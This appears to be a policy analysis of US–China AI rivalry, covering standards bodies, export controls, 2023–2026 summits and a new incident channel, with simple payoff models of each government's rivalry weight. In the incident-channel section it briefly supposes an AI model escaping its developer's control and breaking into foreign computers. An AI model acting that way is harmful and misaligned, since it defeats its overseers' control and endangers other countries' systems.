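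In 2025 the committee published guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people, requirements for the auditors who certify companies, and a document on explaining what machine-learning models do. It was also working on AI incident reporting, the risks of generative AI and a series of standards for testing AI systems. China's national AI standards committee, which mirrors SC 42, held its second "standards week" of the year that December, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). According to ISO, the secretariat was still American in 2026, and Diab's term as chair runs until the end of 2027.

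There is no public count of project leaders by country. The nearest substitute is the list of leaders of the five main working groups. Two come from Ireland's national body and one each from the American, Japanese and Chinese bodies. The Chinese-led group covers computing methods, and its long-term plans include a possible topic related to AGI.

### Who decides to take part

Most of the experts work for companies, which pay for their time and travel. A large American company can employ delegates in London, Frankfurt and Singapore who represent three other countries, as the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) points out, so national totals can understate American involvement. They can also overstate it, since the International Telecommunication Union counts Futurewei, a US-based Huawei subsidiary, as American.

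China's participation is closer to a state decision. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* reports that the Standardization Administration approves projects and represents the country. Chinese authorities also subsidise companies that contribute. But they would probably offer these subsidies at any value of *s*, because the money helps Chinese companies whether or not it hurts American ones.

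American export rules offer better evidence about Washington. The rules restricted what Americans could share with organisations on the Entity List, so some American delegates had to withdraw from standards projects that included listed Chinese companies. In 2022, the year of the first chip controls, BIS exempted certain technology and software to help Americans take part in standards work. An official who wanted to stop every exchange that helped Huawei would have kept the old rule. Still, the exemption is compatible with a high rivalry weight if officials feared Chinese companies would write the standards without American participants.

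*Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023) found that American and Chinese experts readily collaborate on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. The study calls its empirical analysis preliminary. If the pattern holds, it fits the selective reading, but it could also mean that collaboration comes easily mainly where governments leave the work to engineers.

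### Chinese influence at the ITU and the IEEE

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency that writes standards for telephone networks, data transport and related technologies. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional association, also publishes standards. Their rules differ from ISO's in ways that affect what the available figures measure.

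| | ISO and IEC | ITU | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | One standards body per country | Governments, companies and universities | Individuals and organisations |
| How a standard passes | Formal vote by country | Often by default, if nobody comments within a month | Ballot of engineers or organisations |
| Sign of Chinese activity | 373 leadership posts at ISO in 2023, up from 21 in 1998 | 55 per cent of contributions in 2021, up from 4 per cent in 2002 | More members than Japan or Canada |

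The ITU figures come from Klotz, who collected 49,076 contributions made between 2000 and September 2022. A contribution can be a draft standard or a proposed change to one. Chinese organisations submitted 35 per cent of the total and American ones 9 per cent. A third of the Chinese contributions went to the study group on transport and access networks, so these figures are much better evidence about telecommunications than about AI.

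Organisations that submit more contributions may have a smaller share of them accepted. Suppose members submit 1,000 contributions, 550 of them Chinese, and the final standards use 220 of the Chinese contributions and 270 of the others. Chinese organisations would then have supplied 45 per cent of the accepted contributions, but only 40 per cent of their submissions would have been accepted, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else's.

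Nobody outside the ITU can calculate the real rates. *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study ordered by Congress and produced by CIRA, the research centre of the American defence contractor Exovera, found that ITU projects with Chinese support often become standards, largely because the ITU approves most projects once they are established. Between 2017 and 2021, 56 of the 81 topics under study had a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur. In the following period, China held only one of the study group chairs, for which there is more competition. The centre concluded that China dominates where participation is unlimited and does about as well as other active countries where it must compete for posts.

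Subsidies make the counts even less reliable as a measure of influence. Companies rewarded for proposals have a reason to submit weak ones, and the United States Studies Centre reports that other ITU participants have complained about dozens of "low-quality proposals". Exovera's CIRA also found that Chinese official documents emphasize numerical measures of success, such as how many posts Chinese delegates hold and how many Chinese standards become international ones.

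China holds the third-largest number of leadership posts at ISO, but members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, still held 84 per cent of the posts in 2023. American companies consulted for a US government study considered the rules of ISO and the IEC robust. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers these two bodies more promising than the ITU for AI standards because the ITU is more political.

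There is no good way to tell whether countries vote in blocs, because neither ISO nor the ITU publishes how each country voted on a standard. The one relevant public total comes from the September 2022 election for the head of the ITU, in which the American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. That lopsided result may not carry over to AI standards, because Russia had invaded Ukraine that year, and many countries that rejected its candidate might still support a Chinese proposal on AI. The IEEE's membership figures don't help either, since they include many engineers who never work on standards.

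### China's new organisation and America's export packages

China has also created an international body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference, and these are probably the other 28 signatories.

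The organisation's stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. It is not part of the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This averages 1,000 places a year, a small commitment relative to the goodwill it could earn in dozens of countries.

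The American alternative relies more on sales. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI technology, including chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies can propose packages, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The AI Action Plan, published the same month, also called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, including those that set standards.

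Such packages can establish a standard without any committee. A country that buys Nvidia's chips will train its engineers to use Nvidia's software, and switching to Huawei later will be expensive. In the battle of the sexes, the side that moves first has an advantage. If most buyers already use the Chinese design, America's best reply is to adopt it and gain 2, since holding out gains nothing. Even a government with *s* = 0 would therefore want to sign up other countries early, so neither the Shanghai organisation nor the American packages prove a zero-sum outlook.

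China founded its organisation without leaving SC 42, which suggests that it wanted an additional source of influence. The conditions attached to membership could reveal more. If Beijing required members to reject American technology, it would be leaving its own partners worse off in order to hurt America. The same would apply if Washington refused to sell harmless products to any country that joined. The November 2026 chip rule covers Indonesia and Brazil, but it is not clear evidence of such conduct because its stated aim there was to stop buyers from passing chips on.

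### Events that would be more informative

Continued participation in SC 42 is weak evidence because it requires little of either government and gives even a hostile one some influence. Withdrawal would be stronger evidence. If Washington ordered Americans to leave, the United States would lose the chair and the secretariat, and others would write standards that American exporters might still have to follow. Accepting that loss to avoid helping China would imply a substantial *s*, unless the United States was leaving many other international bodies at the same time.

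Rejected drafts would be worth studying if the national bodies released their votes. Countries can have good technical reasons to reject a draft, so the best test would compare votes on similar proposals from American and Chinese experts. If America's allies regularly opposed harmless Chinese proposals, such as definitions of terms, but supported equivalent American ones, they would probably be objecting to the sponsor rather than the content.

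The strongest evidence of cooperation would be a safety test that American and Chinese experts wrote together and both governments then required their own companies to pass. SC 42's planned standards for testing AI could provide a starting point. But to create a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, the experts would have to share some of what they knew about finding dangerous abilities, and each government would have to accept that its country's best model might fail. A voluntary test would be much weaker evidence, because either government could support it in Geneva and ignore it at home.

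## Government talks and agreements on AI safety

Since 2023, America and China have made several promises to each other about how they will handle dangerous AI. Most required neither government to do anything it wasn't already doing. The channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September 2026 would require more, if they use it.

How much a promise reveals depends above all on what the government gives up to keep it, compared with what it would have done anyway. Precision also matters, because no act would violate a promise that is vague enough. Even a precise promise reveals little if the other side could not detect a violation. The best evidence is that a government has kept its promise when doing so was inconvenient, rather than only repeated it.

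### Declarations and talks before 2026

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and promised to cooperate to identify and study the risks. The summit led to an international scientific report, published in January 2025. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts for it. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies on a more demanding plan to test new models before release.

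The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. In March, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Neither is binding, but the exchange of favours is slightly informative. If each success was worth 1 to its sponsor and nothing to the other side, the exchange was worth 1 − *s* to each government, where *s* is its rivalry weight. A wholly zero-sum government (*s* = 1) would have been indifferent to the exchange.

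American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second round never reached the agenda after Trump took office in 2025. But the Biden administration had already gone eight months without holding one, so the change of president only partly explains why the talks stopped.

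In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most precise promise of the period, since a system that launched missiles without a human order would clearly break it. It was also one of the easiest to make, because America had adopted the same policy in 2022 and few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war. Neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures, and the promise doesn't cover AI that analyses radar data and warns a president of incoming missiles. China's agreement still mattered, because four months earlier it had suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

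At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity and neglected national security. The split is weak evidence for the one-sided reading, on which China would accept more than America offers, because signing required almost nothing of China and Britain's refusal shows that a government could object without any wish to hold China back.

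The most practical work has gone on without China. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, the European Union and seven other countries launched an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members have since tested models together. China was not a member, although in February 2025 it presented an association of Chinese research bodies as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. Leaving China out may reflect rivalry, self-protection or both, since sharing methods for finding a model's dangerous abilities could teach others how to use those abilities.

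### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Fudan University, he said on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of China's market to American beef, but not AI. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists no AI item among the results that either government announced at the time. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did say that the two countries would seek to prevent "a zero-sum game". This directly addresses how Beijing sees the competition, but Wang gave up nothing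 by saying it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Both governments would benefit from that, and neither would have to limit its own conduct. Bessent also said that America was able to talk because it was in the lead, and that it would put American values into AI practices and "roll those out to the world". If he expected the talks to spread American rules, he may have thought that America would gain more from them than China, in which case even a government with *s* = 1 would have attended.

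Fudan University interprets his comments as the first public American admission that China is a peer in AI. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same period that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

### The September talks and the incident channel

*America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported in June that Bessent, who was preparing to negotiate with China, regarded Chinese progress as the main danger. In July, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the talks before Xi's visit to Washington. They would be the first talks on AI under Trump. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to agree at most on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

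Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit and focused on creating a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments then announced the channel, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They called the November round the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted the September talks as the first.

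The White House and China's State Council issued nearly identical announcements, which are reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote of "super intelligence" and of another exchange "by November", while the State Council wrote of "AI" and "in November". The difference in name is odd because the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". It matters little in itself, but the two governments evidently had different ideas of what they had agreed, even on a simple point like the name.

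| Summit in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No AI item in the fact sheet; Trump and Bessent spoke of guardrails | Agreement to launch a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | "SI" dialogue, next round "by" November; channel for "SI" incidents | "AI" dialogue, next round "in" November; channel for "AI" incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous "major military actions" | More coordination on security risks; AI always under human control |

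At the same summit, the United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). American officials were more guarded. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

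Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models, but neither government has explained what counts as an "incident". The term could cover a model escaping its developer's control, a criminal using a model to attack a bank, or one government's hackers using a model against the other country. The Washington Examiner reported in July that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models after a hacking incident linked to China. If the channel covered such a case, Washington might have to warn Beijing about an attack it suspected came from China.

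Bessent gave no start date for the channel and no procedure for handling alerts (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Neither government had disclosed who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This exchange, so far only an expectation, could become the most demanding part of the dialogue, since useful advice on testing would help the rival make better models as well as safer ones.

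### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but it named none. It also reported that they discussed superintelligence but not its definition. BigGo Finance is a minor market-news site, so the agreement needs better sourcing before it is treated as a commitment.

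In China's official account, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that, under the military understanding, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, carrying Reuters). These promises differ in scope, since an autonomous gun that shoots down an incoming drone makes a military decision but hardly takes a major military action. "Involved" is also vague, and could describe an officer who studies a target for an hour or one who approves fifty targets in a minute. Neither government has explained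 how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Bessent's wording and Xi's are compatible, and Xi may well have agreed to both in private. But China's account of the meeting gives only Xi's broader wording. If a Chinese autonomous weapon started a major attack, Washington could cite Beijing's earlier calls for human control of weapons, but not a Chinese text confirming that Xi had made this promise to Trump.

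The leaders also took opposite positions on wider rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). Xi's rivalry weight may still be as high as Trump's. Rules that slow the most advanced developers would hold back American companies more than Chinese ones, so a zero-sum government in second place would ask for them too. China has also founded its own AI cooperation organisation, and would have a large say in any rules it produced. Trump's position is equally ambiguous, because a government that wanted fast growth and cared nothing about China would also oppose the rules.

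### Whether human control has "nothing to do with competition"

Bessent argued that rivalry over AI would not affect the military understanding, because agreeing that no major operation should start without a human had "nothing to do with competition". He was describing a narrow exception to the competition, since he said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

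Whether the exception can last depends on how good autonomous weapons become. Suppose that today's systems are so unreliable that if a country removed human control, it would cause an accident in which it loses 1 and its rival loses 1. Removing control is worth −1 + *s* to that country, which is negative unless *s* is 1. Both countries would then keep humans involved without any agreement, and Bessent would be right.

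If the systems improve so that an army can react faster without human approval, a country that removes human control alone gains 2 and its rival loses 6. The move is then worth 2 + 6*s*, which is 2 to a government with no rivalry and 8 to a wholly zero-sum one. The understanding would now matter a great deal to the competition between the two countries, and each would want proof that the other was keeping to it. Such proof would be hard to get, because an inspector who saw a human operator at a console could not be sure that the software would wait for the operator in a war.

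The November promise is easy for the United States and China to keep now but may become harder later. US military policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and China has advocated human control of weapons at the United Nations for years, so both could make the promise without changing any weapons.

### Grading the commitments

In the table, "cost" means what America and China give up by doing what they promised. The table includes the network of institutes for comparison, although China is not a member.

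| Commitment | Cost | Precision | Verification | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Very low | Low | None | Summit led to a scientific report |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | Very low | Low | None | Little that outsiders can trace |
| Geneva dialogue, 2024 | Low | Low | Easy, since meetings are visible | One round |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Very low | Fairly high | None | Outsiders cannot tell |
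| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Moderate | Moderate | Members see each other's tests | Several joint tests, without China |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Low | Moderate | Easy | September talks; November round unconfirmed |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Low to create, higher to use | Low | Partial, since some hidden incidents come out later | None known |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Low at present | Low | None announced | Outsiders cannot tell |
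| "Minimum guardrails", 2026 | Unknown | None | None | None known |

These grades are partly a matter of judgement, but no commitment shared by America and China scores well on all four measures. The two governments can write more exact agreements when they want to. Their Board of Trade is working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods in each direction. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November and has a working group on agriculture. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips, and that early results there could build trust.

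### What a warning would prove

In the model, a statement that changes nothing has zero value whatever the rivalry weight, so a small gain in approval at home is enough for a leader to sign it. The Lima statement and the military understanding are close to this case. Both are consistent with the zero-sum reading, because two governments that wanted only to harm each other could have agreed to them.

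The incident channel could provide much better evidence. Suppose an American laboratory loses control of a model, which starts breaking into Chinese computers. Without a warning, there is a 1 per cent chance that China mistakes this for an attack and retaliates, starting a conflict in which each country would lose 500. A warning removes that danger, an expected gain of 5 for each country. It also reveals an American weakness, so America loses 1 and China gains 1. Overall, America gains 4 and China gains 6, so sending the warning is worth 4 − 6*s* to America. A government would send it without expecting anything in return only if its *s* were below two thirds.

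If China later sends a similar warning, the gains are reversed, and the two warnings together bring each country 10. The exchange is then worth 10(1 − *s*) to each government, which is positive if the government's weight *s* is below 1 and zero if the government is strictly zero-sum. Two governments that both value such an agreement for these effects therefore can't both be strictly zero-sum on that issue, though each might still have a weight close to 1 on chips.

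The inference fails if each government believes it will gain more than the other, as Bessent may have believed about the spread of American rules. It also fails if one government wants the channel for another purpose, such as learning which American models have weaknesses. A record of warnings that were accurate, prompt and embarrassing to the sender would largely rule out these explanations. Outsiders might never see that record, because both governments have reason to keep warnings secret.

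As of 5 December there was no public sign that either side had used the channel. It was also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue had taken place, though the two governments may count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as that round. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to settle the tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce there, before the truce runs out on 10 January, so they may have little time for AI. Agreeing on what counts as an incident and setting a date for a first test message would improve the channel's grades more than another statement about human control.

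## What the indicators show together about perceived competition

In one week of November 2026, the US government tightened its rules on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Anyone following only chip exports or only summits would misjudge both governments. The table compares all six indicators. "Cost" means the cost to the government that makes or allows a choice.

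| Indicator | Who chooses | Cost | Speed of response | Direction since 2017 | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Governments | Moderate to high, mostly borne by exporters | Days to months | Much wider, with some reversals since 2025 | Selective, with strong rivalry over chips |
| Open-weight releases | Companies, with government consent | Low so far | Days for a release, months for a rule | More releases, but China is drafting licences | Selective |
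| Migration | Individuals, within visa rules | Moderate, but felt years later | A year or more | Fewer arrivals in America, more returns to China | None clearly |
| Joint papers | Scientists, within funding rules | Low to moderate | Two to three years | More papers, but further below the expected number | Selective, weakly |
| Standards | Mostly companies in America, the state in China | Low | Years | More countries take part, but China has founded its own AI body | Selective, weakly |
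| Safety agreements | Governments | Very low so far | Weeks, around summits | More promises, few of them precise | None clearly |

### Which evidence deserves most weight

The decisions that deserve the most weight are those that governments make themselves and that require them to give something up. Summit promises also come from governments, but so far they have required very little. Migration and joint papers mostly reflect the choices of individuals, who respond to salaries, families and grants as well as to official policy.

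These other influences make the record noisy. Suppose a hostile government's policies would cut joint papers by 10 per cent in a year, while a relaxed government's would leave the number unchanged. Suppose also that other influences add random, normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A fall of 10 per cent is then only 1.13 times as likely under a hostile government as under a relaxed one. If the standard deviation were 5 points, it would be 7.4 times as likely. Licensing decisions have much less of this noise because officials make them directly.

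Even when an indicator's total is uninformative, the part that reflects government decisions can still be informative. For example, Congress dropped a measure that would have punished scientists for writing papers with certain Chinese institutions. That decision is better evidence of Congress's attitude than any count of such papers.

Costs are harder to establish than the table implies. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) found that decoupling led Chinese companies to patent more but earn less, with no comparable effect on American companies. If American officials expected this, they thought restrictions would cost little and could have imposed them without feeling much rivalry. Some American chip makers did lose a lot of money, but that might not have troubled an official looking at the whole economy very much.

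### The zero-sum reading and the threat of retaliation

If Washington sees AI competition as zero-sum, its decision to license chip sales to China needs an explanation. One explanation, attributed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports Rift in Trump Administration Over Nvidia Chip Sales to China* (2026), is that Washington hopes to keep China dependent on American suppliers.

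Fear of retaliation is another explanation, with better evidence behind it. Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026), in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, report that Lutnick resisted restrictions on Nvidia's chips because he thought they would start a trade war. Trump described one side of the debate as "you don't want to insult China". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, found that the Commerce Department had added no companies to its Entity List in more than a year.

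Let *r* be the loss a government expects from retaliation. A ban is then worth −*c* − *r* + *s*·*d*, so the government imposes it only if *s* is above (*c* + *r*)/*d*. With the earlier figures of *c* = 2 and *d* = 5, an *r* of 2 raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8. A government with *s* = 0.7 would ban the sale to a rival that could not retaliate, but not to China, which can withhold rare earths. A lenient year is therefore weak evidence that a government's rivalry weight is low.

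But this argument fails for the strictest version of the zero-sum reading. If Beijing saw the competition as wholly zero-sum, and withholding minerals hurt America more than China, it would normally withhold them whatever Washington did about chips, so Washington would gain nothing from restraint. The threat to withhold them works only if Beijing would rather keep trading, which means its own *s* is below 1.

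The trade measures announced at the summit are harder to reconcile with the zero-sum reading than the incident channel is, because neither government has yet given up much for the channel. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that most of the planned tariff cuts cover non-sensitive goods such as farm products and holiday decorations. Both governments expect to gain from these cuts, so they can't both have *s* = 1 in every area. The zero-sum reading best describes American policy on the most advanced chips.

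### The selective reading and controls that keep widening

The selective reading is hard to disprove because every government restricts some things and trades in others. Testing it requires specifying which things governments would restrict. If governments restrict only what endangers them, controls should widen only when the danger grows or when companies find a way around the existing rules.

The American rule of November 2026 partly fits. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents it as bringing rented chips into line with existing controls on shipped ones, so the Bureau's aim may not have changed. But the rule also gives factories fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not restricted, as Morrison Foerster explains.

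China's draft catalogue fits less well, because it also covers solar power. The commerce ministry says that such technologies have uses in sensitive fields, but protecting a profitable industry is a likelier reason for restricting the manufacture of solar cells. A government with *s* = 0 might do that too, since a monopoly is worth having even for a government that wishes its customers well. The selective reading still holds, but governments evidently restrict some things for commercial advantage as well as safety.

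### The one-sided reading and China's draft catalogue

The timing of China's draft catalogue gives little support to the idea that it was a reply to American pressure, as we would expect if the United States were the main driver of the race. The draft appeared while the two governments were making progress in their talks on AI safety, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The ministry did point to export controls in other major economies, but it also said that it had adjusted the catalogue routinely since 2001, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

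DigiChina's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* also describes China's own long history of limiting foreign investment, which Beijing justified by broad ideas of national security that included food. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that officials and companies in both countries use the AI race as a reason to avoid regulation, so the race rhetoric may not be purely American either.

Beijing wants the power to keep China's best models from leaving the country, so it is competing, regardless of who started the competition. The one-sided reading is still right on some important points. American chip controls came before China's mineral controls and did more damage, and nothing in the catalogue suggests that Beijing is racing to build AGI.

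The selective reading fits the whole pattern best of the three, provided it allows for strong rivalry over advanced chips and some plain protectionism.

### Does rivalry differ by issue?

If Powell is right that concern for relative gains depends on a state's circumstances, *s* could be high for chips and low for medical research. The evidence so far puts only rough limits on *s*.

| Issue | Washington's *s* | Beijing's *s* |
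|---|---|---|
| Chips | Probably substantial, but below 1 | Unclear, since refusing imports hurt America little |
| AI models | Probably below 1, since it let Llama spread | Probably below 1, but untested on a model better than America's |
| People | Unclear, since immigration politics and fear of spying explain most rules | Probably below 1, since it lets students leave |
| Military accidents | Unclear, since promises have cost little | Unclear, for the same reason |

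Different conduct on two issues does not prove that *s* differs between them. Suppose a government has *s* = 0.7 for everything. A chip ban that sets it back by 2 and its rival by 5 is worth −2 + 0.7 × 5 = 1.5 to it. An accident warning system that benefits each side by 5, because accidents hurt both, is worth 5 − 0.7 × 5 = 1.5. The government would therefore impose the ban and cooperate on the warning system with the same *s*. To show that *s* varies, conduct on the two issues would have to imply contradictory limits on it, and the estimates of gains and losses are too uncertain to establish a contradiction.

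A single national value could still lead an analyst to predict the wrong decision. If the true weights on a rival's gains were 0.8 for chips and 0.2 for models, the average would be 0.5. The government would block a chip sale from which it gained 3 and its rival 5, since 3 − 0.8 × 5 is −1. An analyst using the average would expect it to allow the sale, since 3 − 0.5 × 5 is 0.5.

### Divisions within each government

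The dispute over Megaspeed's suspected diversion of Nvidia chips shows how much depends on which department decides. Curi and Caputo's sources say that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and that Lutnick promised to look into it. The Commerce Department denies that the conversation took place. A second article, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), cites sources who say that Trump approved chip curbs three times while Lutnick stalled.

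If those sources are right, Trump repeatedly backed tougher rules, so the long gap before the rule on rented chips is weaker evidence about him than it first appears. An observer who saw only the published rules would have inferred a low American *s*. But the sources are anonymous and clearly side with Lutnick's opponents, and Trump took neither side in public.

The two departments could have the same *s* and disagree only about what chips do for China. Suppose both set *s* at 0.7 and agree that a sale brings America 3. If Treasury thinks China gains 6, it values the sale at −1.2. If Commerce thinks dependence will leave China worse off by 1, it values the sale at 3.7. Personal ambition may also play a part, since Lutnick and Bessent both wanted to be treasury secretary.

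Bessent wants tighter chip controls, but he is also the official who speaks for the AI safety talks, as EconoTimes reports. He evidently sees no contradiction between the two, so it would be wrong to divide the administration into hawks and doves.

Outsiders know less about such disputes in Beijing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the Washington Post that the more influential officials want to end China's reliance on Nvidia's chips altogether, while Chinese leaders also want to keep pace with American AI companies. Importing more chips would help China keep pace but make it harder to end that reliance, so Beijing's decisions on imports may change with the balance between these groups even if its view of America stays the same.

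### The trouble with a single index

Averaging scores for the six indicators would give a result that depends on the weights, and nothing in the data determines which weights are right. Suppose a two-part index in which chip restrictions rise from 40 to 70 points and restrictions on open models fall from 60 to 40. With equal weights the index rises from 50 to 55, so rivalry seems to be growing. If models count three times as much as chips, the index falls from 55 to 47.5.

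Indicators can also share a cause. American chip controls appear directly in the export record, and they may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) examines this connection. Investigations of scientists affect both migration and joint papers. Two independent signs of rivalry, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise the probability of rivalry from 50 to 90 per cent. If the second sign follows from the first, the probability should rise only to 75 per cent.

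Existing composites measure strength in AI, not rivalry, but they have similar problems. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025) gives the United States 68.1 points and China 59.4. It also cites 2024 figures in which America had almost 12 times as much private AI investment as China, and 40 notable models to China's 15. The scores are close largely because of how the index converts such different quantities into points. Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) lets users choose the weights, which shows the problem but does not solve it.

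Even a single component, such as AI adoption, can be unreliable. CSIS compares three surveys of it. In the first, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. In the second, organisations in Greater China and North America were almost level, at 56 and 57 per cent. In the third, which covered people instead of organisations, 26.3 per cent of America's working-age population used AI, against 15.4 per cent of China's.

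### Measures of decoupling

Measures of decoupling avoid arbitrary weights by tracking one kind of connection. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling and Dependence*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, defines decoupling as complete when one country's patents never cite the other's, and integration as complete when they are as likely to cite foreign patents as domestic ones. China depends more on America if Chinese patents cite American ones more often than American patents cite Chinese ones.

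*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) adjusts for the rapid growth in the number of patents. Its measure for China amounts to

*p* = (*n*ᵤ / *x*ᵤ) / (*n*꜀ / *x*꜀)

where *n*ᵤ and *n*꜀ are the citations that Chinese patents make in a year to American and Chinese patents, and *x*ᵤ and *x*꜀ are the numbers of earlier American and Chinese patents available to cite. A value of 1 means no preference for domestic patents. In an invented example, Chinese patents make 2,000 citations to a pool of 100,000 American patents and 6,000 to a pool of 200,000 Chinese ones. Only a quarter of the citations go to America, but *p* is 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67, so an American patent is two thirds as likely to receive a citation as a Chinese one.

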